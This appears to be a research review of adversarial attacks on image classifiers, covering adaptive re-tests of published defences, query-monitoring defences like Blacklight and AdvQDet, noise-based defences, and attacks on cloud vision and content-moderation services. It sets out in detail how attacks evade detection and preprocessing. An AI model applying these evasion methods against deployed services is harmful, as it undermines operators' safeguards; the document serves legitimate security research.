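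Thermometer encoding illustrates how the attacks worked. It writes each pixel value as a row of binary digits, so with ten digits 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel don't change the row, so the loss changes in steps. The attack runs the model unchanged to get its answer, but uses a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced this to 30%, which is less than adversarial training achieves alone.

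For defences that use randomness, the attack computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average. One such defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its developers had called testing more of the random choices "computationally impossible". The attack lowered the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

All of these attacks need the weights, but a black-box attack had already shown that thermometer encoding was weaker than claimed. The defence's own developers claimed 80% accuracy under white-box attack, but their transfer attack from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, so the white-box claim was already wrong when it was published.

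In the same month, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a query-based method called SPSA to attack defences whose gradients were useless. SPSA works much like NES, but its random directions contain only +1s and −1s. The researchers first repeated each defence's original test, so the starting figures below differ slightly from the published ones.

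| Defence | Dataset and ε | Original test | Re-test | Attack that did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | PGD with averaging |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% | none (SPSA left 51%) |

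An attack that used only the model's output scores broke both JPEG compression and PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each picture towards the training data. The guided denoiser is more instructive for an operator who keeps the weights secret. It had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks from teams that did not know which defence they faced. Its "white-box" test was actually a transfer attack from the undefended classifier, and the denoiser easily removed that perturbation. But the denoiser is a neural network that does not mask gradients, so PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero. The denoiser had stopped many transfer attacks even though every picture tested had an adversarial example within ε. Uesato and colleagues did not report how many queries a score-based attacker would have needed to find these examples.

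Adversarial training came out well in this comparison too. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of pictures.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences, each built on a different idea, from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They needed almost no new techniques, and argue that the developers already had the right tools but had used them badly.

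Ensemble diversity (ADP in the earlier CIFAR-10 table) shows that small changes to an attack could be enough to break a defence. In the original evaluation, the defence had 48.4% accuracy against ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues gradually modified the attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
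| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from a wrong answer | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Another defence combined many small classifiers with an error-correcting code. It reported 57% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031 and almost 40% at ε = 0.5. No classifier can really achieve the second figure, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture uniform grey. Its developers nevertheless took the accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. The high figures turned out to result from a numerically unstable calculation at the end of the network. An attack that bypassed this calculation and used a few standard refinements reduced accuracy to under 5%.

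K-winners-take-all is the most interesting of the thirteen defences for a black-box attacker. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the prediction changes abruptly. The developers designed it to make gradients useless. With adversarial training, they reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but they had tested it only with transfer attacks, not query-based ones. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the model's behaviour over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 attack steps.

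It isn't clear that this attack is query-based. Tramèr and colleagues call it black-box and motivate it with finite differences, but their published formula averages the model's gradients, which requires the weights. If the attack works from scores alone, it takes about two million queries per picture, far more than most of the laboratory tests allowed. A defence like this could look robust for a long time on a service that limits queries.

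Several of the thirteen defences kept some robustness. An attack on ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, reduced its accuracy from 50% to 32%. The accuracy of Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images, fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The underlying network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the blending added almost no robustness.

### What black-box attackers could do against them

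White-box attacks on the full model caused most of the failures in these three studies. Query-based attacks clearly broke PixelDefend and JPEG compression, and may have broken k-winners-take-all. A defender could therefore argue that the other defences would still protect a service whose weights are hidden.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested that argument on nine defences from 2018 or later, four of which were also among Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen. Their attacker has between 1% and 100% of the training data. The attacker sends those training images to the defended model, trains a surrogate on the labels it returns, and computes adversarial examples on the surrogate with six standard white-box methods. A weaker attacker trains the surrogate on the original labels and never queries the target.

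They measured each defence by how much accuracy it added over an undefended network under the same attack. If the undefended network keeps 40% accuracy and the defended one keeps 60%, the defence adds 20 points. Seven of the nine defences added less than 25 points on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. At least two of the four defences that Tramèr and colleagues had also attacked must be among those seven, so secrecy helped some of them only a little.

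Mahmood and colleagues left out score-based and decision-based attacks because a small amount of randomness in a defence can be enough to stop them. This is reasonable for the randomised defences in their sample, but less so for k-winners-take-all, which is deterministic. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack that sees only labels can match gradient-based attacks if it runs long enough, whereas the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The nine defences may therefore be weaker against an attacker who runs a long attack than Mahmood and colleagues' results suggest.

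### Times to failure

The table below lists ten defences and the number of months between each one's first public version, often a preprint or a conference submission, and its re-test. The last row covers the most recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines predictions from several layers and resolutions. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed it in August 2024, and by November a group that included Carlini and Tramèr had found severe gradient masking in it.

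| Defence | Public | Re-tested | Months | Claimed | Re-tested accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Oct 2017 | Feb 2018 | 4 | 80% | 30% | white-box |
| Random resizing and padding | Oct 2017 | Feb 2018 | 4 | 32.8% | 0% | white-box |
| PixelDefend | Oct 2017 | Feb 2018 | 4 | 75% | 10% | query-based |
| Guided denoiser | Dec 2017 | Feb 2018 | 2 | 75% | 0% | white-box |
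| Ensemble diversity | Jan 2019 | Feb 2020 | 13 | 48.4% | 0% | white-box |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | May 2019 | Feb 2020 | 9 | 50% | 0.16% | disputed |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | May 2019 | Feb 2020 | 9 | 50% | 32% | white-box |
| Mixup inference | Sep 2019 | Feb 2020 | 5 | 57% | 43.9% | white-box |
| Error-correcting codes | Dec 2019 | Feb 2020 | 2 | 57% | under 5% | white-box |
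| Ensemble everything everywhere | Aug 2024 | Nov 2024 | 3 | 62% | 11% | white-box |

The datasets and values of ε differ between rows, so the accuracies are comparable only within a row. The median interval is four months. The ICLR 2018 defences in the table failed before the conference met at the end of April.

These intervals depend more on when researchers ran the re-tests than on the defences themselves. Nine of the ten re-tests date from February 2018 or February 2020, when large studies were finished. The 13-month interval for ensemble diversity is too long, because Dong and colleagues had already reduced it to 2.4% with a score-based attack in December 2019, at a larger ε. Each defence was as weak on its first day as when it was re-tested, so an attacker who worked out the same attack privately could have broken it within a week.

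A defence that nobody re-tests has no interval, so it appears to last. If ten equally weak defences come out in one month and researchers attack only five, the other five will seem to have survived. Tramèr et al. and Mahmood et al. chose defences mostly from leading conferences, so an obscure defence can keep its published figure indefinitely. The ICLR 2018 study is least affected by this problem because it covered every defence of the type it examined at one conference. Seven of the nine failed, which is the best available estimate of how often new white-box claims from that period were wrong, though the sample is small.

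### What has lasted

Attackers have studied adversarial training far more than any defence in the table, but its accuracy under attack has fallen far less. The original CIFAR-10 network, public since 2017, was 47% accurate under PGD. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it in 2020, almost three years after its release, it was about 44% accurate.

In a broader comparison, Gomes tested eleven published CIFAR-10 defences under a 25-step PGD attack and then under AutoAttack, both at ε = 8/255. Nine of them, mostly refinements of adversarial training, lost between 1 and 8 points, about 4 on average. The other two had looked the strongest under PGD.

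| Defence | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine other defences | 35.5–66.5% | 48–70% | 33.5–61.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67% | 39% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73% | 39% |

The accuracies move in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 pictures, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the two large drops are well beyond that. Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to the heavy label smoothing used in both defences. SPSA missed the masking completely, even though it doesn't use the model's gradients, so the failure of a query-based attack is weak evidence that a model's gradients are sound.

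RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. At the end of 2024, the best published figures were 75.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and 62.1% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Both came from MeanSparse, which takes a trained robust network and suppresses small variations in its internal signals. The original networks scored 73.7% and 59.6%. Suppressing small variations can also mask gradients, so the gain of roughly two points deserves more suspicion than the rest of the accuracy, which comes from adversarial training with larger networks and more data.

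### Letting language models do the re-testing

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. In 2025, Carlini, Tramèr and other researchers tried to automate them. Their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, gives a language-model agent the code of a published defence and asks it to produce adversarial examples. It also includes exercise defences, which are written to be clean and easy to attack. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. An agent built on a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Much of the difficulty seems to come from messy research code, which an agent has to get running before it can attack the defence.

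At a 21% success rate, automation would break two of the ten defences in the table within about a day of release, but the median time to failure would remain about four months. At 75%, the median would fall to the time an agent takes to run. Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the true rate in late 2026 is probably well above 21%, but how far above is unknown.

The choice of which defences to re-test could change sooner. Experts need weeks for a re-test, so they choose prominent defences. An AI agent could attack every new defence, including those that no researcher would bother with. Only its successful attacks would be conclusive, so operators should not treat a failed attack as proof that a defence is robust.

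### When the operator changes the model

All of these re-tests used a fixed model, but operators replace their deployed models. After an update, saved adversarial examples become a transfer attack on the new model, with the old one as the surrogate. How many still work depends on what changed. Going by Djilani and colleagues' transfer tests, many would still work after a switch from one ordinary network to another, but very few would if the new network were adversarially trained.

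Retraining a robust model from scratch may also help. In the MNIST challenge, a single independently trained copy of the network was a poor surrogate for the original. Tramèr and colleagues note that two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can differ greatly internally.

Whether adversarial examples survive a model update also depends on the attack. Methods that look for the smallest perturbation stop just beyond the decision boundary, while PGD often pushes the picture far past it, so a small shift of the boundary should defeat many minimal-perturbation examples but few from PGD. Decision-based attackers, who move along the boundary towards the original picture, would probably lose the most examples to an update, unless they stop early and keep some distance from the boundary.

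An update can also make a model vulnerable to attacks that the old version resisted. Daniele Angioni and colleagues showed in 2024, in work on what they call robustness-congruent adversarial training, that this happens even when the new model is more robust overall. If the old model resists attacks on 60 out of 100 pictures and the new one on 62, the update may have fixed 12 pictures and broken 10 that were safe before. The operator has to compare results picture by picture to find this, because the totals show only the net change.

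Robustness falls further when the update is a defence. With adversarial training alone, the ResNet-18 used in ME-Net had more than 40% robust accuracy, but adding ME-Net reduced this to 32%. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all also made adversarially trained networks less robust. In each case, the added component weakened the attack used during training, so the network was never trained on the adversarial examples it needed. Tests run with the same weakened attack would have shown the operator an improvement.

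## Experiments with defences that monitor or randomise queries

The defences in the previous section process each picture separately. An operator who hosts a model can also compare queries. A query-based attack sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do, and a stateful defence stores past queries to detect this pattern. Other defences add randomness to the model, which makes each answer less useful to an attacker.

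### Comparing a query with its neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first such defence against adversarial examples. It is designed for a service where every user needs an account and sees only the model's output labels. The defence processes each new query in three steps.

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training pushes it to give similar lists to a picture and to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it.
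2. The defence finds the 50 most similar lists among the same account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator bans the account and the defence clears that account's stored queries.

They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, sent in random order, would raise an alarm.

Two label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.05, each aiming for one chosen wrong label, still succeeded every time, since a banned attacker can open another account. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and raised 288 alarms. The label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and raised 6,377. The defence increases the number of accounts an attacker needs for each adversarial example.

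Both results equal one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate possible with this defence. The store of past queries is empty after a ban, and the defence compares each new query with 50 earlier ones, so the first alarm can come only at the 51st query. An attacker can therefore make 50 queries per account without raising an alarm, however good the encoder is, and attacks that use fewer queries require fewer accounts.

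Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that disguise the similarity between their queries. The best of these succeeded on 76% of pictures, with 13,400 queries and 97 alarms. When they replaced the encoder with plain distances between pixel values, the same attack raised 12 alarms, so an attacker needed about eight times as many accounts when the encoder was used.

### What Blacklight changes

Attackers may be able to replace banned accounts so cheaply that bans don't stop them. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) therefore compared each query with those of all users and rejected suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. Switching accounts doesn't help an attacker evade this check, and a false alarm denies an innocent customer only one answer.

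To compare each query quickly with all users' past queries, Blacklight reduces each picture to a short fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it rounds the 3,072 pixel values in steps of 50 and writes them in a row. It then computes a hash for each of the 3,053 runs of 20 neighbouring values and keeps the 50 largest hashes. A hash is a random-looking number from which nobody can recover the original values. A slight change to the picture affects few runs, so most of the 50 hashes stay the same. Blacklight rejects a query that shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint. A secret number mixed into the hashes stops attackers from computing fingerprints themselves.

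Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four datasets, with up to 100,000 queries per picture. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 2 to 7 queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. No attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected the queries it detected. The same attacks succeeded on 78% to 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures against the 2019 defence when the attacker kept switching accounts. That defence detected fewer than 2% of the attack queries because it cleared its store after each alarm and so could flag at most one query in 51.

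### What the threshold does

Suppose ten attack queries and ten ordinary ones arrive. The invented figures below show the largest number of hashes each query shares with any one earlier query.

- Attack queries: 48, 46, 44, 41, 37, 31, 27, 22, 18, 9
- Ordinary queries: 19, 12, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0

The defence rejects any query that shares more than T hashes.

| Threshold T | Attack queries rejected | Ordinary queries rejected |
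|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 7 | 0 |
| 15 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 |

The two groups overlap, so the operator can't reject all ten attack queries without turning away two customers.

Li and colleagues measured the same effect on CIFAR-10 when they lowered T from 25 to 15. With a perturbation budget four times their usual one, the share of Boundary Attacks that Blacklight detected rose from 40% to 95%, though for HopSkipJump it stayed at 40%. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. Because most traffic is ordinary, even a rate this low can make most alarms false. If a service gets a million queries a day and 1,000 of them belong to attacks, it would produce about 7,400 false alarms, so about seven alarms in eight would be false even if the defence caught every attack query.

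### A limit on detection

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a ceiling on what such a defence can detect. In the simplest case of their model, an input is a single number, and the defence rounds it to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if an earlier query rounded to the same one. Each ordinary query belongs to a whole number of its own and causes a false alarm only if it strays into a neighbour's range. The attacker takes an ordinary query and adds random noise with standard deviation β, as NES does to measure a slope. If F is the false-alarm rate, the detection rate D satisfies

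$$D \;\le\; 1 - \left(2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)\right)(1 - F),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The first bracket is the probability that the noise moves the number by more than half a unit.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is 95.5% for β = 0.25, 68.3% for β = 0.5 and 38.4% for β = 1. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 10% at β = 0.5 raises the ceiling only to 71.4%. In this model, when an attacker spaces queries further apart, the operator cannot undo the effect by adjusting the threshold.

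For inputs made of d numbers, the published formula raises the first bracket to the power d. The resulting upper limit on detection is still valid but rules out almost nothing. With ten numbers and β = 0.5, the limit is 99.999%. The exact probability that at least one of the ten numbers moves by more than half a unit is 97.8%, and using it in the proof lowers the limit to about 2%.

Their second theorem replaces rounding with any encoder that roughly preserves distances, and the ceiling again falls as β grows. They also measured the trade-off on large samples of real pictures for Blacklight and PIHA, a similar defence that uses a perceptual hash (a fingerprint designed to stay the same as long as the picture looks the same). Higher detection always meant more false alarms, and both defences did badly on ImageNet once β exceeded 0.01.

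Spacing queries further apart also hurts the attacker, because gradients estimated over larger steps are less accurate. The theory leaves open whether an attack can still work when its queries are far enough apart to avoid detection.

### Four defences re-tested in 2023

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that it usually does. They re-tested the 2019 defence as well as Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA (a malware detector for industrial devices). Their method adapts existing attacks to an unknown defence by learning from how the defence reacts. They tried it with six attacks, using 100 inputs per setting and at most 100,000 queries per input. The table gives some results for the three defences that reject queries.

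| Defence | Data | Attack | Goal | Success, unmodified | Success, adaptive | Queries per success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | NES | chosen label | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | any wrong label | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | NES | chosen label | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | HopSkipJump | chosen label | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
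| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | any wrong label | 29% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | HopSkipJump | chosen label | 0% | 91% | 29,998 |
| IIoT-SDA | malware | Square Attack | any wrong label | 57% | 100% | 615 |

NES needs about 900 queries per image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and Blacklight raised that number by a factor of 1.7. Blacklight did better against HopSkipJump on ImageNet, where half of the attacks failed and the rest needed tens of thousands of queries.

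Unmodified attacks spread over a few accounts defeated the 2019 defence. Square Attack succeeded on 98% of pictures with an average of 67 queries and 2 accounts, while HopSkipJump needed 1,063 queries and 21 accounts. The original tests had suggested that an attack would need at least hundreds of accounts. Part of the difference is that Square Attack uses scores, which the defence's designers assumed the service would hide, and can succeed with any wrong label. HopSkipJump had neither advantage, but its perturbations were limited in the Euclidean norm instead of the maximum norm.

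When Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold to the equivalent of T = 15, every attack they ran still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million pictures from the collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Li and colleagues had measured 0.0% at the default setting on CIFAR-10 itself. A larger store gives each new picture more chances of an accidental match, which may explain the difference.

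### Claims of 0% and the 2026 re-test

Several groups then designed defences to withstand the 2023 attack. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that comparing each query only with the most similar earlier one discards too much information. Their defence links each query to several similar earlier ones, so that an attack's queries form a connected graph while ordinary queries stay scattered. A statistical filter picks out suspicious graphs, and a neural network trained on graphs then decides which are attacks. They report that the 2023 attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this defence, which had a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

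GWAD analyses the changes between successive queries rather than the images. AdvQDet uses an encoder trained on adversarial examples and answers a suspicious query with the label it gave to the most similar earlier query.

In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-tested all three defences in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They write that all three had been reported to hold the 2023 attack to 0% success, but the developers of Query Provenance Analysis had reported 4.08%. The re-test found success rates far above both figures.

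An existing attack, Square Attack, broke GWAD without modification. GWAD's developers had limited perturbations only in the Euclidean norm. At ε = 0.05 in the maximum norm, Square Attack succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images within 8,000 queries, and GWAD detected 0.7% of the queries. At ε = 0.01, the attack succeeded on 63.8%, and almost all of those adversarial examples were also within GWAD's Euclidean limit.

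Query Provenance Analysis had also been tested mainly against Euclidean attacks. The unmodified Square Attack at ε = 0.05 succeeded on 32.5% of 200 ImageNet images, even though the defence detected 98.1% of its queries. A defence with a high detection rate can therefore still fail if the few queries it misses are enough for the attack to succeed.

AdvQDet held up best. It detected 99.57% of the queries in the 2023 attack, which never succeeded. Unmodified Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of pictures, always with its first query, when the defence had no earlier query to compare it with. Ali and colleagues then designed an attack whose queries look less alike to the detector. They also strengthened Square Attack and let both attacks restart several times. The table shows the cumulative share of the 200 pictures successfully attacked.

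| Defence | Attack | One run, ε = 0.05 | Several runs, ε = 0.05 | More runs, ε up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Provenance Analysis | stronger Square Attack | 59.5% | 67.5% (5 runs) | 96.0% (15 runs) |
| Query Provenance Analysis | new attack | 34.5% | 54.5% (5 runs) | 87.5% (15 runs) |
| AdvQDet | stronger Square Attack | 14.0% | 24.5% (10 runs) | 49.0% (22 runs) |
| AdvQDet | new attack | 21.0% | 39.0% (10 runs) | 75.5% (22 runs) |

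The AdvQDet paper tested its defence at ε = 0.05, so the results that contradict its claim are 21.0% and 39.0%, not 75.5%. Repeated runs also depend on the defence deleting its stored queries in between. Query Provenance Analysis deletes them every 24 hours, so five runs would take less than a week, whereas the paper had estimated that an attacker who relied on these resets would need 333 days. Nobody has specified how often AdvQDet's store would be cleared, and an operator able to keep the queries longer would slow the attacker down.

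AdvQDet also raises false alarms that its developers had not measured. On a set of German traffic signs, 90.7% of the signs for a 30 km/h limit matched a sign of a different class. A stricter definition of similarity reduced this to 31.8%, and reduced the rate for stop signs from 16.4% to 0.5%. Because AdvQDet reuses the label of the earlier query, each false match can give an innocent user a wrong answer.

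### Many accounts, or no preparatory queries

A defence that keeps a separate history for each account depends on accounts being expensive. With 50 free queries per account, an attacker with 20 accounts can make 1,000 queries on one picture, the full number that Djilani and colleagues allowed in their tests of robust ImageNet models.

A shared history removes this loophole but has drawbacks. Blacklight's fingerprints take up about 2 GB per million queries, so a busy service has to delete them regularly. False alarms may also be more common in practice than in the experiments, because test datasets contain few repeated pictures. Real customers resend a photograph when the connection fails, or upload a popular image that thousands of others also upload, and Blacklight would reject every copy after the first.

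A record of past queries does not help against a transfer attack, which sends no trial queries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest pairing their defence with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples computed on several other networks. In their test, the training reduced the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. They also point out that an attacker who will accept any misclassified picture can just submit ordinary ones, since a network with 92% accuracy gets about one in 13 wrong.

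Hybrid attacks fall in between. BASES needed an average of two or three queries per picture against undefended networks, which leaves a stateful defence very few queries to compare. Li and colleagues simulated a similar situation by giving an attacker perfect gradients, so that PGD finished after 3.13 queries on average. Blacklight detected 81% of these attacks, and the other 19% finished before it raised an alarm.

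### Adding noise

An operator can also make each answer less reliable. The random noise defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input before the model classifies it. Other versions add noise to the features inside the network or to the scores it returns.

Noise interferes with the comparisons that an attack depends on. Suppose an attacker wants to find which of two pictures has the lower margin, and the margins differ by 0.02. If the noise gives each margin a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07, and the attacker picks the wrong picture 39% of the time. The attacker can reduce this standard deviation by a factor of √m by sending each picture m times and averaging the answers.

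| Copies of each picture (m) | Queries per comparison | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 39% |
| 10 | 20 | 19% |
| 50 | 100 | 2% |

Averaging recovers most of the lost information, but an attacker limited to 10,000 queries can now make only 100 reliable comparisons. Doubling the noise would require four times as many copies, but the operator can't add much noise without reducing accuracy on clean pictures.

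Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) report in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* that a ResNet-50 with random noise defence has a robust accuracy of 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% on ImageNet under Square Attack. The ImageNet figure is higher than the zero that Yatsura and colleagues measured without a defence, but the model still misclassifies most images under attack.

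Ali and colleagues proposed randomly cropping and resizing each picture, or rotating it, instead of adding noise. Against an attacker with 100,000 queries who averaged over 10 copies, random cropping kept accuracy 9.4 percentage points higher than noise did on ImageNet, while rotation was only 0.9 points better than noise on CIFAR-10. The designers of random noise defence had concluded that averaging over more than 10 copies helps an attacker little. Ali and colleagues found that averaging over 50 copies weakened the noise defence considerably, while their own transformations held up better. With 50 copies, rotation's lead over noise on a ResNet-18 was 4.6 points.

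Noise added to the scores can mislead an attacker who compares them, but if it leaves the predicted label unchanged, it has no effect on a decision-based attack, which uses only the label. Later researchers found that one such defence failed against decision-based attacks.

Randomness and monitoring should work well together, because stateful defences are built to notice an attacker who sends 50 copies of one picture. The 2026 re-test supports this. Adding random cropping to AdvQDet reduced the new attack's success from 21.0% to 11.0% in one run at ε = 0.05, and from 75.5% to 49.0% after 22 runs with ε up to 0.09. Cropping also made the attack's queries easier to recognise, raising the share detected in the first run from 41% to 56%. Success in a single run rose from 11% to 17% when the attacker had 5,000 queries instead of 700 and adjusted the attack to the cropping.

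### Malware and text

Similarity between queries seems to be a weaker signal for malware than for photographs. IIoT-SDA failed to stop some attacks that had not been adapted to evade it. Unmodified SurFree, a label-only attack, succeeded on 91% of inputs with about 210 queries. With the adaptive method, five of the six attacks had success rates of at least 97%. However, these attacks changed a grid of numbers computed from a program's code, and the changed grid may not correspond to a program that still runs.

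Aqib Rashid and Jose Such reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with Android and Windows malware. They found that stateful defences based on similarity were much less effective there, because attackers don't modify programs the way they modify images. Their own defence, MalProtect, combines several signs of an attack, and they report that it reduced malware's evasion rate by more than 80%. Like Blacklight's 0% in 2020, this figure comes from the defence's own developers, so it deserves the same caution until others have attacked MalProtect with equal effort.

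Results for text resemble the image results more closely. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight reduced the success rate of a word-substitution attack on a film review classifier from 100% to 0%. A preliminary adaptive version of the attack raised the rate to 78%, but it changed a fifth of the words on average, which a human reader might well notice.

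## Tests and incidents on live image and security services

In most of the experiments so far, researchers ran the target model themselves and passed each perturbed image straight to the network. Someone who attacks a live service has to upload a file, which the service decodes and resizes before classifying it. The service also charges for the answer and may close the account if the image breaks its rules.

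### What an upload does to a perturbation

*Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) tested three score-based attacks, first on a local model and then through a cloud interface, to measure how much of their effect carried over. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, with ε = 0.05 in the maximum norm and at most 1,000 queries per picture. The final version of the paper was published at a workshop in April 2025.

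SimBA, an attack that adds or subtracts one random pattern at a time, succeeded on about 5% of pictures both through the cloud interface and on the local model. Square Attack did much worse through the cloud interface than on the local model, as did Bandits, an attack by Ilyas and colleagues that uses prior knowledge of the gradient. Wu and colleagues published the success rates of Square Attack and Bandits only as charts.

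The paper refers to "cloud APIs" throughout, but its results name no commercial service. It mentions Google Cloud Vision and Imagga only for the formats they accept and, in Google's case, the price. The only service it describes is DeepAPI, an open-source test service that the researchers built, which runs three well-known ImageNet networks. The experiment therefore shows how a realistic upload weakens an attack but doesn't provide a success rate against any company's model.

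Wu and colleagues give three reasons for the drop. The first is JPEG encoding, which discards fine detail to save space. A perturbation of a few brightness levels is mostly fine detail.

The second is resizing. If an attacker uploads a 1,000 × 1,000 version of the dog photograph, the service shrinks it to 224 × 224 by bilinear interpolation, which in its simplest form computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones. The small picture has 50,176 pixels, so at most 200,704 of the million uploaded pixels affect the answer. The gradient at any of the other 80% is zero. This hinders Bandits, which has to estimate gradients. It explains less about Square Attack, because a large uniform square is still a square after shrinking. Resizing probably weakens the attack's initial one-pixel stripes more, since averaging neighbouring stripes partly cancels them.

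The third reason is that some attack code produces pixel values that an image file cannot store. Bandits, for example, doesn't clip pixel values, so it may raise a value of 250 to 263. A local model can still process 263. A real attacker therefore could not have achieved some of the success that researchers reported for Bandits on local models.

Live tests are also slow and expensive. A cloud service takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer, so 1,000 queries sent one after another take between 8 and 33 minutes. At about $1 per 1,000 requests, repeating the whole experiment for one attack on a commercial service would cost up to $1,000. Wu and colleagues think this is why most researchers test on local models.

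### Attackers who allow for the preprocessing

Attackers who know what these steps are can adapt to them. *FAdeML* (2018) pointed out that most attacks of the time ignored the noise filters that often precede a classifier. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reported that such filters weakened every white-box attack it tested, and recommended that attackers include the filters in their optimisation.

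A black-box attacker first has to find out which preprocessing steps the service uses. In 2022, Chawin Sitawarin, Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini found that a single preprocessing step could make decision-based attacks up to seven times less effective. They then identified the step using a few hundred queries, and attacks that took it into account worked as well as attacks on a network without preprocessing.

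Unknown preprocessing protects a service only briefly. If identifying it takes 500 queries and the attacker then attacks 1,000 pictures, the identification adds half a query per picture. An operator could change the preprocessing from time to time, which would force the attacker to identify it again.

### Five cloud platforms in 2019

In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) attacked the detectors that Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft sold for finding violent, political or pornographic pictures. Ordinary image processing fooled every detector they tested about 100% of the time.

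The two studies differ mainly in how much the attacker could change the picture. Li, Ji and colleagues set no limit ε on the change. They added noise, removed the colour, converted pictures to pure black and white, replaced random pixels, or brightened the whole picture. For the last two, they increased the strength until the attack succeeded. Their weakest brightness setting added about 25 levels to every pixel value, about twice the 13 levels that ε = 0.05 allows, and their strongest added 204.

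They also measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average squared change grows. For a uniform change of Δ levels,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{\Delta}\ \text{decibels}.$$

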